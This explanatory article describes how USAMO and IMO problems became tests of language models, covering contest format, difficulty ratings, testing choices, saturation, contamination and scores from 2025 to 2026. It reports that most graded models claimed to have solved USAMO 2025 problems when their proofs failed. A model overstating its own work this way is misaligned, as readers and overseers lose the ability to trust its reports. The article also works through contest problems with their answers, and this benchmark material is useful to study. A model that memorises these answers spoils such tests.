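# The USAMO and IMO as tests of language models: saturation, reuse and the search for fresh problems

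## The two contests and how models are tested on them

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are yearly mathematics contests for school students. In each, contestants get six problems over two days and must write proofs rather than just give answers. The USAMO helps determine the American team for the IMO, where each invited country may enter up to six contestants. Researchers and AI companies also use problems from both contests to test language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model the same problems the students had and grade its proofs on the same scale.

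### Format, marks and medals

American students reach the IMO through a series of exams run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), starting with two multiple-choice tests, the AMC 10 and AMC 12. At least the top 2.5% on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12 advance to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions and lasts three hours. MAA then adds each student's AMC 12 score to 20 times their AIME score and invites those with the highest totals to the USAMO. Students who came up through the AMC 10 take a junior olympiad, the USAJMO, instead. In 2026 MAA invited about 600 students to one of the two olympiads, roughly the top 11% of AIME participants, according to its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026). The best of them attend a summer programme, and further tests determine the IMO team of six.

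Both contests run over two consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours each day. The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) allow pens, rulers and compasses but not books, calculators or computers. Countries propose the IMO problems, which must be new to competitions, and a jury of team leaders picks six from a confidential shortlist. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, with partial credit for real progress, so a perfect paper scores 42. The USAMO uses the same seven-point scale.

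The IMO jury sets the scores needed for medals after the papers are marked. At most half the contestants win a medal, unless two thirds of the jury agree to exceed that limit, and gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Because many contestants tie on each score, the jury can rarely match these proportions exactly. In July 2026, 666 contestants sat the IMO in Shanghai. Half of that is 333, but the nearest possible totals were 313 and 349 medals, according to Myers's *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026), and the jury chose 349. Gold then required 29 points, silver 23 and bronze 16, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Gold had required 35 points in 2025 and only 24 in 2021, the latter according to a list of past cut-offs on the forecasting site Manifold, in *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* A "gold-medal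 score" for a model therefore depends on the year, and 30 points would have won gold in 2026 but not in 2025.

### The order of difficulty and the MOHS rating

The problems normally get harder over each day, so 1 and 4 are the easiest, 2 and 5 are in the middle, and 3 and 6 are the hardest. The marks of two strong teams at IMO 2026, the American and the British, follow this pattern only loosely. The American marks come from the official results (IMO, 2026) and the British marks from the British Mathematical Olympiad. A team of six can earn at most 42 points on each problem.

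| Team | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 28 | 27 | 42 | 38 | 30 | 207 |
| United Kingdom | 42 | 19 | 8 | 42 | 41 | 11 | 163 |

Everyone on both teams solved Problems 1 and 4. Neither team had much trouble with Problem 5, and the Americans did slightly better on Problem 6 than on Problem 2. The jury has to order the problems by expected difficulty before any contestant has tried them.

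Researchers who want a finer measure of difficulty use the MOHS rating, which Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, gives to individual problems. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) describes a scale that rises in steps of 5 from 0, for a problem too easy for the IMO, to 60, though Chen rarely goes above 50. A problem rated 5 is the easiest that could appear at the IMO without lowering its standard. Problems rated 25 fit comfortably in the middle slots, and 35 is the highest rating that should appear there. Usually only a handful of contestants solve a problem rated 45. A problem rated 50 is among the hardest the IMO has ever set, with perhaps fewer than five solvers. Chen rated the problems of IMO 2024, in order, at 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40, which is close to the ideal pattern. He rated those of USAMO 2025 at 10, 30, 30, 5, 20 and 45.

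The ratings assume a well-trained student. They also count fiddly details as difficulty, since a proof with a gap loses marks. Chen consults contest statistics but does not follow them blindly. At IMO 2017, contestants averaged 2.304 points on Problem 2 and 0.042 on Problem 3, but he rated both 40. He reasoned that graders had marked Problem 2 too generously and that it had left students too little time for Problem 3. He calls the ratings personal opinion. In *MOHS was a mistake*, written under his blogging name, vEnhance (2024), he advised advanced students to stop using the scale because arguments over it had become a waste of their time.

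A problem's difficulty for people is also only a rough guide to its difficulty for models. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, runs language models on recent contests. In its tests on IMO 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5 points out of 7 on Problem 3 and only 1 on Problem 1 (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). Still, MOHS ratings allow comparisons between papers that nothing else allows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has mapped them onto a ten-point scale on which AIME questions range from 2 to 6. USAMO and IMO problems with a MOHS rating of 5 to 15 count as 7, those from 20 to 35 as 8, and those from 40 to 50 as 9.

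### Final answers and proofs

The AIME consists of final-answer problems, whose answers are numbers or expressions that a program can check. On the AIME, the answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999. For example, the first question of the 2025 AIME I asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 divides 9b + 7 exactly when it divides 56. With b above 9, b + 7 must be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. Only the answer is graded, so 70 earns the point even if the reasoning is wrong or missing.

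A proof problem asks for a written argument, which a grader reads for completeness and rigour. Problem 5 of USAMO 2025, reproduced with the rest of the exam in *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), is a proof problem, although it is worded like a request for an answer. Each entry in row n of Pascal's triangle is raised to the power k, and the sum of these powers is divided by n + 1. The problem asks for which positive integers k the result is a whole number for every positive integer n.

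The answer is all even k, and it is quick to rule out odd k. Row 2 of the triangle is 1, 2, 1, so the sum for that row is 2^k + 2. If k is odd, dividing this by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so no odd k works. The hard part is showing that every even k works for every n.

Somebody who tries a few small cases will soon guess "even". That guess would earn full marks on an AIME-style test but very little at the USAMO. Petrov and colleagues had former olympiad contestants grade eleven models on this USAMO. They found that the models often did something similar in their proofs, asserting without argument that a pattern they had noticed in small cases always held.

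Proof problems at this level also take much longer to solve. In remarks quoted in the post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that top human solvers need about 10 minutes for an AIME problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem. The drawback of using proofs as a test is that marking them requires experts or a carefully checked automatic grader.

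### How testers give a paper to a model

Students all take the contest under the same rules, but whoever tests a model has to choose the rules, and those choices can change its score a great deal.

Petrov and colleagues put one USAMO problem in each prompt (the text the model receives), with a short instruction before the problem. They told the model that human judges would grade its answer, that it should include every step, and that stating only the result would not be enough. For final-answer contests, MathArena instead asks the model to put its answer in a marked box, where a program can find it.

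Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and current models produce a long stretch of working before the answer. A cap on tokens works roughly like an exam's time limit, because an answer that reaches it is cut off unfinished. Petrov and colleagues set the cap at 64,000 tokens for six of their eleven models. Some companies have used the students' time limit instead. In its own test on IMO 2025, OpenAI gave an experimental model two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet and no tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A time limit constrains a machine only weakly, even when the conditions nominally match the students', because a company can put far more computing power into the same hours.

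Testers usually do not let models use tools such as a calculator, a programming language or web search on olympiad problems. MathArena lets models run code on Project Euler, a website whose problems call for programming, but caps the number of runs at 20 per problem. A model with web search could find the solutions that people post online soon after a contest.

Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how they are scored. Models produce their answers partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Its solve rate is the probability that it solves a problem of a given kind in one attempt. MathArena normally estimates this by running the model on each problem four times and averaging the marks. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds gives a much higher figure. If the solve rate is p and the attempts are independent,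 the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a solve rate of 25% and four attempts, this is about 68%. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 69% on the hardest AIME questions of 2025 but solved every one at least once in four attempts.

With best-of-n, the tester generates n attempts and submits or counts only the best. For proofs, choosing the best attempt is a task in itself. On IMO 2025, Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per problem and then choose one by judging its own proofs in a pairwise knockout tournament. GPT-5 came top with 38% of the marks. One of the human judges looked through a sample of the raw proofs and estimated that without this selection the models' scores would probably have fallen below 10%. That estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, but the gap is large enough that any comparison of best-of-32 and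 single-attempt scores should label which is which.

### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, describes the AIME as saturated. By May 2026 the top model had reached 97% on it, and the exam was mainly useful for testing smaller models and trying out new training methods. Whether a test is saturated therefore depends on which models are being compared. On USAMO 2026, the two leading models scored 98% and 95%, but the exam still separated Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 74%, from Claude Opus 4.6, at 47%.

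A test is contaminated if its problems, solutions or close copies of them were in the model's training data, or if the model can look them up during the test. Balunovic and colleagues also count it as contamination when developers use the test score to tune a model or choose between versions of it. A fresh problem became public only after the model was trained, which rules out the most direct form of contamination, training on the problem itself.

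People easily confuse saturation with contamination because both go with high scores. A table of results shows saturation but usually not contamination, since a high score on an old exam may come from skill or from memory. A saturated test needs harder problems, whatever their age, while a contaminated one needs new problems, which may turn out to be too easy.

USAMO 2026 was nearly saturated almost immediately. Students first saw it in March, and by May the leading models had nearly full marks. Old problems can also stay hard. In 2025 Epoch AI gave Google's Deep Think two problems from IMO 2024, rated 35 and 40 on Chen's scale. Solutions to both had been online for about a year, so they could well have been in the model's training data. It still failed each problem in all ten attempts, which shows that publication had not made these problems easy. Ten failures do not prove that the solve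 rate was zero, since a model that solves a problem 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one trial out of twenty.

Apex, a set of twelve final-answer problems from 2025 contests, is a milder case. MathArena chose the problems because the leading models of August 2025 had all failed on them. By May 2026, the problems had been public for at least nine months and much stronger models had come out, but the best score was still 80%.

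## Why olympiad papers became standard test material

Researchers turned to olympiad problems because models had saturated easier tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition questions. By early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 could reach 97.0% on GSM8K and 84.3% on MATH with the right prompting, according to *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024). Chen, Qin and Shu (2025) wrote in *RIMO* that such scores left researchers little choice but to move on to IMO problems. University textbooks and research journals also contained harder mathematics, but the olympiads had several practical advantages.

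### What the contests offered

Mathematicians have already checked olympiad problems. A selection committee reviews countries' proposals for originality, depth and difficulty before the IMO jury sees the shortlist. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) chose shortlist problems for their tests largely for this reason. They argued that because the committee looks for solution ideas that are as new as possible, a model cannot solve the problems by combining standard steps from well-known ones. The shortlist also comes with official solutions, so testers don't have to write an answer key.

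Olympiad problems can be solved with school mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wanted problems that a model could not solve simply by citing a theorem from a graduate course. A test that depended on such theorems would not separate how much a model knows from how well it reasons.

Each contest paper also comes with the marks of the students who sat it, so a tester can place a model among them. At IMO 2024, 58 of 609 contestants won gold and only five solved the hardest problem, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The shortlist has about 30 problems a year, but the two dozen or so that the jury leaves out have no IMO marks for comparison because no contestant sits them there.

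The archive of olympiad problems is large and free. He and colleagues downloaded PDF files from official contest websites. For *Omni-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) took 3,242 of their 4,428 problems from contest pages and the rest from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website where contest students post and discuss problems. Problems from the AoPS forum needed far more cleaning. Gao and colleagues found 17,502 there and kept 888, after dropping those with fewer than three posted answers and those whose answers disagreed. Each contest also adds six new problems every year, which no earlier model can have trained on.

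The IMO's prestige also helped make olympiad papers standard test material. *About the Prize*, published by XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds a prize for AI systems that do well at olympiad mathematics, says that IMO gold medallists are 50 times as likely as the average holder of a Cambridge doctorate to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The comparison explains the contest's appeal, but it may not hold for machines. A teenager who wins gold probably also has the curiosity and persistence that research takes, which an AI system that solves the same problems may lack.

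### From the Grand Challenge to AlphaProof

The early history of olympiad testing runs from 2019 to 2024, and current models have long since overtaken the scores in it.

In 2019 Daniel Selsam and other researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the IMO. They wanted to avoid arguments over marking, so they suggested that the AI receive each problem in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and answer with a proof in Lean. A computer can check every step of such a proof, and the proposed rules allowed ten minutes for the check.

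Progress towards this goal needed a set of practice problems, and Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) supplied one in *MiniF2F*. They translated 488 problems into formal statements by hand, spending about 15 minutes on each. They concentrated on algebra, number theory and inequalities because geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in the formal languages of the time. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, they wrote the answer into the statement, which sometimes made the problem much easier. GPT-f, a language model that OpenAI had trained to write formal proofs, proved 24.6% of the test statements in Lean at the first attempt. In Metamath, an older language in which even simple arithmetic takes many steps, it proved 1.3%.

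In November 2023 XTX Markets (2023) launched the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Half was for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard in an approved competition, and the rest was for progress towards that standard. The rules required models to read the problems as students do and to write solutions that people could read. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, a discussion among Lean users, described these requirements as a big difference from the Grand Challenge. The first progress prize opened in April 2024, and the second, later that year, used 100 newly written problems.

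Two large collections also appeared in 2024. OlympiadBench, by He and colleagues, combined mathematics and physics, and the best model they tested, GPT-4V, scored 21.70% on the mathematics. Omni-MATH, by Gao and colleagues, contained only mathematics, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest score on it, 60.54%.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest on the paper, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

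AlphaProof learned by writing proofs and having Lean check them. Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million natural-language problems into Lean. A second model searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on those that Lean accepted, so that it could attempt harder statements. During the IMO, the system kept learning this way, practising on variations of the contest problems until it found a full solution. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later described AlphaProof in a *Nature* paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

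The systems worked under different conditions from the students. People translated the six problems into formal language by hand, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while the students had nine hours for the whole exam. However, AlphaProof had to find the answers itself before proving them, which the miniF2F statements had not required.

Since then, AI companies have come to use the two contests routinely to test their models. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025), written by current and former Google DeepMind researchers, reports separate scores on USAMO 2025 and a reworded IMO 2024 for fifteen systems built on models from seven companies. The researchers had used the same test material while developing Gemini Deep Think, the model with which Google reached gold-medal standard at IMO 2025. When OpenAI announced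 its own gold-medal score that summer, Alexander Wei still called it a "longstanding grand challenge", according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

### Where the datasets get their problems

The published collections differ in size and purpose, but many of their problems come from the same few contests. The table shows the sources of the problems in five collections. For *PolyMath* (2025), a multilingual test, it covers only the hardest of four levels. The IMO figures include shortlist and longlist problems.

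| Dataset | Mathematics problems | From the IMO | From American contests leading to the IMO | Largest other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | 40 (8%) | 120 (25%), AMC and AIME | MATH dataset, 260 (53%) |
| OlympiadBench | 6,142 | 509 (8%) | none listed | Chinese college-entrance questions, 4,009 (65%) |
| Omni-MATH | 4,428 | 308 (7%) | 217 (5%), including 133 from the USAMO | Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, 2,281 (52%) |
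| PolyMath, top level | 125 | 33 (26%) | 12 (10%), USAMO | Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, 30 (24%) |
| RIMO | 791 | 791 (100%) | none | none |

The IMO's share is small in the three older collections, which combine olympiad problems with easier material. That easier material often comes from related contests. Many questions in the MATH dataset, which miniF2F draws on, come from the AMC and AIME, so the American exams supply more of miniF2F than the 25% in the table. A single student tournament supplies over half of Omni-MATH. Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner (2025) complain in *EEFSUVA* that such tests draw mainly on the IMO and related contests and so represent only one tradition of problem solving. This overstates the IMO's share of the problems but fairly describes where the hardest ones come from.

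The supply of those problems is also small. The IMO sets six problems a year and had set fewer than 400 by 2023. OlympiadBench lists 509 IMO problems from 2006 to 2022, but the contest papers of those 17 years contain only 102, so the others must come almost entirely from the shortlists. Mahdavi and colleagues tested models on 455 problems from the shortlists of 2009 to 2023, and PolyMath and RIMO draw on shortlists from many of the same years. Several of these datasets therefore share problems, so a model's results on them confirm one another less than they seem to.

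### What an olympiad score was supposed to show

Evaluators hoped to measure several abilities with a single olympiad score. Luong and colleagues chose the IMO because its problems require rigorous multi-step reasoning and more novelty than applying known formulas. Explaining why OpenAI's result mattered, Wei likewise stressed sustained creative thinking and multi-page proofs that are hard to verify. When the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize began, IMO president Gregor Dolinar went further and spoke of testing whether AI could match "the highest cognitive functions of human beings".

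Rigour is the easiest of these to lose when an olympiad problem becomes a test item. Gao and colleagues excluded proof problems because they were too hard to mark, while He and colleagues kept 1,748 proof problems across mathematics and physics but left them out of the scores because no accurate automatic marking existed. Chen and colleagues rewrote 335 problems for one part of RIMO so that each had a whole number as its answer. In one example, instead of proving that certain circles meet in a point, the model is asked how many points the circles have in common. They say that the rewriting preserves the difficulty, but a model could guess a small number without proving anything. The other part of RIMO asks for proofs but breaks longer ones into up to four smaller steps, which reveals part of the proof's plan.

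Grading only the final answers in a dataset of IMO problems would have made the models available around the start of 2025 look far better at olympiad mathematics than they were. Mahdavi and colleagues recruited seven evaluators, all with national olympiad medals or relevant doctoral training, to judge complete solutions by these models. The best model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got only 3.8% of the solutions fully right. On problems with a definite final answer, it gave the right one 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini got 48.3% of the final answers right, and 14.3% of the solutions behind those right answers were correct. The percentages for final-answer problems probably rest on few cases, but the gap is wide enough to be convincing even with a small sample.

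Even full marks for complete proofs are open to interpretation. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, reports a common objection that solving contest problems is no great feat for an AI system, because the problems are designed to be solvable with techniques a keen high-school student knows, and the system can draw on a vast body of text. Selsam's own description of the IMO lends the objection some support. In September 2020 he told Quanta Magazine that its problems were the hardest kind that "smart people can be taught to solve somewhat reliably". If people can be trained to solve such problems, a machine trained on far more examples than any student sees might solve them without being inventive in general.

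Bradford, a high-school student, disagrees. He points out that many old problems have no readily available solution and that models often find approaches nobody expected. He once invented a problem and solved it in about forty minutes, and GPT-6 then found a much cleaner solution in about three. IMO results also suggest that knowing the standard techniques is not enough. Nearly all contestants have trained in them, yet only five of 609 solved the hardest problem of 2024. The difficulty lay in seeing which techniques to use and how to combine them. Gowers found it very impressive that AlphaProof could come up with a non-obvious construction on the 2024 paper, and said this was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

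The reply counters the claim that contest success is mere recall, but it gives less support to the idea that contest success shows general mathematical ability. Zheng and colleagues chose olympiad problems partly because solving them rarely requires defining a new mathematical concept, which the provers of 2021 could not do. Mathematicians regularly define new concepts in their research. They also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and they work without knowing whether a solution exists, while a contestant knows that one exists and that a student could find it within a few hours. Nature Asia (2025) noted in its summary of the AlphaProof paper that the system still had limits on other kinds of difficult problem.

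Later models have also used their skill outside contests. Bradford mentions an AI proof of Erdős Problem 4, one of the research questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though the AI needed prompting from a former gold medallist. He also finds that models good at solving olympiad problems are poor at writing them, a skill many former contestants have.

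## How scores rose from near zero to full marks

Most leading language models earned almost nothing on a new USAMO paper in March 2025, but several models got full marks on a new IMO paper in July 2026. Results on the two papers in between, IMO 2025 and USAMO 2026, show how quickly the scores rose. Testing rules differed, so the number of attempts and the choice of graders matter for every score.

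### USAMO 2025

The first of these tests began within hours of the exam's release. Petrov and colleagues had eleven models solve each problem four times, and four experts marked the proofs. All four had been on a national IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. Two experts marked each solution independently. The USAMO does not publish a marking scheme, so the team wrote one for each problem, using solutions from the AoPS forum that the experts had checked. The experts first practised marking on three problems from the previous year's exam. They marked most solutions without knowing which model had written them, but solutions from five models added later were not fully anonymous.

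Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less out of 42, which is under 5%. They included OpenAI's o1-pro and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and the original version of DeepSeek-R1. Only one of the seven models' 168 solutions earned all 7 points, an attempt at Problem 1 by xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged only 1.2 points despite costing $228 to run.

The other four models did much better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points, or about 25%, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini averaged 9.1 and 8.0. A new version of DeepSeek-R1, released in May 2025, scored highest with 12.6 points, or 30%, and all its attempts together cost 91 cents.

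MathArena's papers differ on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the exam. Petrov and colleagues call it the only model available before the problems became public that earned more than a trivial score. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best score of any model released before the exam at just under 5%, which excludes Gemini. Google announced the model in the same month as the exam, so the two papers can differ by a few weeks at most. The other three high scorers came out after the exam and could in principle have been trained on its problems.

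Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. On the four harder problems, no model averaged more than 0.6 points out of 7. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 got full marks on Problem 1 in all four attempts. That problem asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d once the odd number n is large enough. For k = 2, n² = ((n − 1)/2) · 2n + n, so the two digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, and both grow with n. A similar calculation for any k shows that no digit is smaller than n/2^(k−1), rounded down. After the idea of writing out the digits, the proof needs only algebra, which most of the models were already good at.

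The graders noted the first serious error in each failed solution and sorted these errors into four kinds:

- faulty logic, including leaps that the proof did not justify
- assumptions that were false or that the model had not proved
- a wrong approach from the start
- mistakes in algebra or arithmetic

Faulty logic was the most common error. For example, o3-mini often called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. Many models also tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts, so more attempts probably wouldn't have helped them much.

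The models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem, even when they had not, whereas students who fail usually know it. In two of the few exceptions, both attempts at Problem 2, o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous proof. A reader who could not check the mathematics would therefore have had no way to tell the rare good proofs from the rest.

Some of the errors looked like side effects of training on final-answer problems. Developers often train a model by rewarding it when the answer in a marked box is correct, and many models boxed an answer even when a problem asked only for a proof. On Problem 5, about powers of the entries in Pascal's triangle, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even k satisfy the condition, but then reasoned that the answer had to be a single whole number and boxed 2.

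### IMO 2025

In July 2025, publicly available models still could not reach the 19 points needed for a bronze medal at the IMO. Balunovic and colleagues tested six of them on that year's paper, letting each model choose the best of its 32 proofs for each problem. They repeated the procedure four times, and two human judges marked each chosen proof. Of the models available at the time of the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 13.3 points, or 32%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, reached 16.

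Some faults from March had become less common. Gemini 2.5 Pro had often cited nonexistent theorems in its USAMO proofs, but did so less often on the IMO paper. The models also boxed fewer of their proofs. Grok 4, however, often gave an answer with almost no explanation, and it averaged only 5 points.

Four models took both the USAMO and the IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 10.3 points on the USAMO to 13.3 on the IMO. The other three fell, even though each could choose among 32 proofs on the IMO. o3 went from 9.1 to 7.0, o4-mini from 8.0 to 6.0, and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 from 12.6 to 2.9. The IMO problems may have suited DeepSeek-R1 badly, but its USAMO score may also have been inflated, because the model came out two months after those problems did.

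Two unreleased systems, one from Google and one from OpenAI, did far better on the same IMO paper. Each scored 35 points, exactly the gold-medal cut-off, by solving every problem except the sixth. Five students got full marks that year.

The two companies had their proofs graded differently. Google DeepMind (2025) entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and was among the first companies whose results the IMO officially graded and certified. OpenAI did not enter. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), it decided to try the problems after its experimental model had done well on related tasks, and it published its result before Google did. In an announcement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that three former IMO medallists had independently graded each proof.

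Both systems worked in ordinary language, unlike AlphaProof a year earlier. Wei attributed OpenAI's result to general-purpose reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and to more computing power during the test. Extra computing power probably explains part of the gap between the unreleased systems and the public ones. Google later released a variation of Deep Think that, by the company's own account, scored 61% on IMO 2025, against 83% for the version that had entered the contest.

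### USAMO 2026

Public models caught up over the following months. In December 2025 a version of DeepSeek's V3.2, running inside software that organised its work on each problem, scored 86% on the Putnam, the American contest for undergraduates. The contest's official jury marked the answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* says this score would have placed the model among the top three human participants.

When MathArena tested models on USAMO 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with 74.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest with 60.7%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 51.2%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, released in April, raised the top score to 98.2%. A jury of models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution.

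Each of these percentages is a whole number of points out of 168, which fits MathArena's usual four attempts at a 42-point paper. If MathArena used four attempts, GPT-5.5 lost three points in total, GPT-5.4 lost eight and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 89. The exam was therefore close to saturated for OpenAI's models, while other leading models still lost a quarter or even half of the marks. Still, Step 3.5 Flash, a much cheaper model near the bottom of the published list, scored 44.6%, well above the best result that Petrov and colleagues had recorded on the previous year's paper.

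Some models' proofs had also become easier to read. The human judges consistently found GPT-5.4's solutions the easiest to follow. It divided long arguments into sections and smaller claims, each stated precisely. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to explain its intermediate steps before giving the final result. Some open-weight models wrote less clearly. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B often left out important details, and GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that the judges struggled to read.

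Other developers used the same exam to promote new models. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a score of 36 out of 42 for its M3 model, according to LLM Stats' leaderboard page *USAMO 2026*. Two language models marked each proof, and the lower mark counted. The score puts M3 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but the comparison is loose because no human reviewed the marking.

### IMO 2026

Students sat the 2026 IMO on 15 and 16 July, and seven of them got full marks. The first announcements of perfect scores by AI systems followed within about a week. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, they came from two Chinese companies, Huawei with its system Celia and the social media company Xiaohongshu with its model dots-note-3.0.

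Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) had entered its model in the contest. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that nobody was allowed to help the model and that its solutions went to the IMO organisers for grading. It also said no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. The Standard does not say who graded Celia's solutions.

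Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that Xiaohongshu achieved this score with dots-note-3.0, which was still in beta and was the lightest of the three models in its family. The company promised to release the model's weights "in the near future".

Anthropic ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 and described it in the model's July 2026 system card, the technical report it publishes with a new model. The model wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, without tools. Three language models judged each solution, which counted as correct only if all three accepted it. They accepted all 24. For each problem, human experts then marked one solution that Anthropic had specified in advance, and they gave all six full marks.

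Anthropic allowed up to 256,000 tokens for each solution, four times the limit that Petrov and colleagues had set for most of their models in 2025. One of the 24 attempts used all of them, so Anthropic ran it again with a setting that makes the model think less. A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had earned 47% of the marks on USAMO 2026. The two exams differ, but an easier exam is unlikely to explain so large a jump to full marks.

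Outsiders also tested released models on the exam. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the startup Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each, according to The Standard. Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, tested eight models. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41, losing one point on Problem 3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to grade proofs in both the Anthropic and the Cline tests but was not tested in either.

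Four open-weight models reached the gold-medal cut-off of 29 in Cline's test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro each scored 30. GLM 5.2 scored 21, which would have earned bronze, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 3.6 35B A3B scored 16, just enough for bronze.

These totals probably overstate what the models would score in a single sitting. Cline ran each model several times, partly because it had to fix faults in its own software, and then added up the best score on each problem. A model that reached 30 this way could easily fall below 29 on one attempt. Language models also did all the marking. Two graded each proof with its author's identity hidden, and a third resolved any differences between their grades. Results can also depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test but only 35 in Cline's, even though Cline counted its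 best attempt at each problem.

The four open-weight gold medallists all got full marks on Problems 1, 4 and 5 and lost points only on Problems 2, 3 and 6. The British and American teams also had the most trouble with those three. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad, one member of the British team got full marks on the paper, and none of the other five earned more than one point on either Problem 3 or Problem 6. One of those five still won gold with 29 points by solving the other four problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash fully solved only three problems and reached its 30 points with partial credit on the rest.

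The best-known figure from Cline's test is the 12 cents it paid for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which covers only the model's best run. Even so, olympiad proofs had become far cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect paper cost $3.23. In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues had paid about $54 per run for GPT-5, which averaged 16 points, although each run included 32 proofs per problem.

The table below gives the main scores from the four papers.

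| Paper | Model | Score | Attempts | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Seven lowest-scoring models | under 5% each | average of 4 | human experts |
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | average of 4 | human experts |
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 30% | average of 4 | human experts |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | best of 32, averaged over 4 runs | human experts |
| IMO 2025 | GPT-5 | 38% | best of 32, averaged over 4 runs | human experts |
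| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, contest version | 83% | one entry | IMO |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 83% | one set of solutions | three former IMO medallists |
| USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | average, probably of 4 | model jury, then people |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | average, probably of 4 | model jury, then people |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% | average, probably of 4 | model jury, then people |
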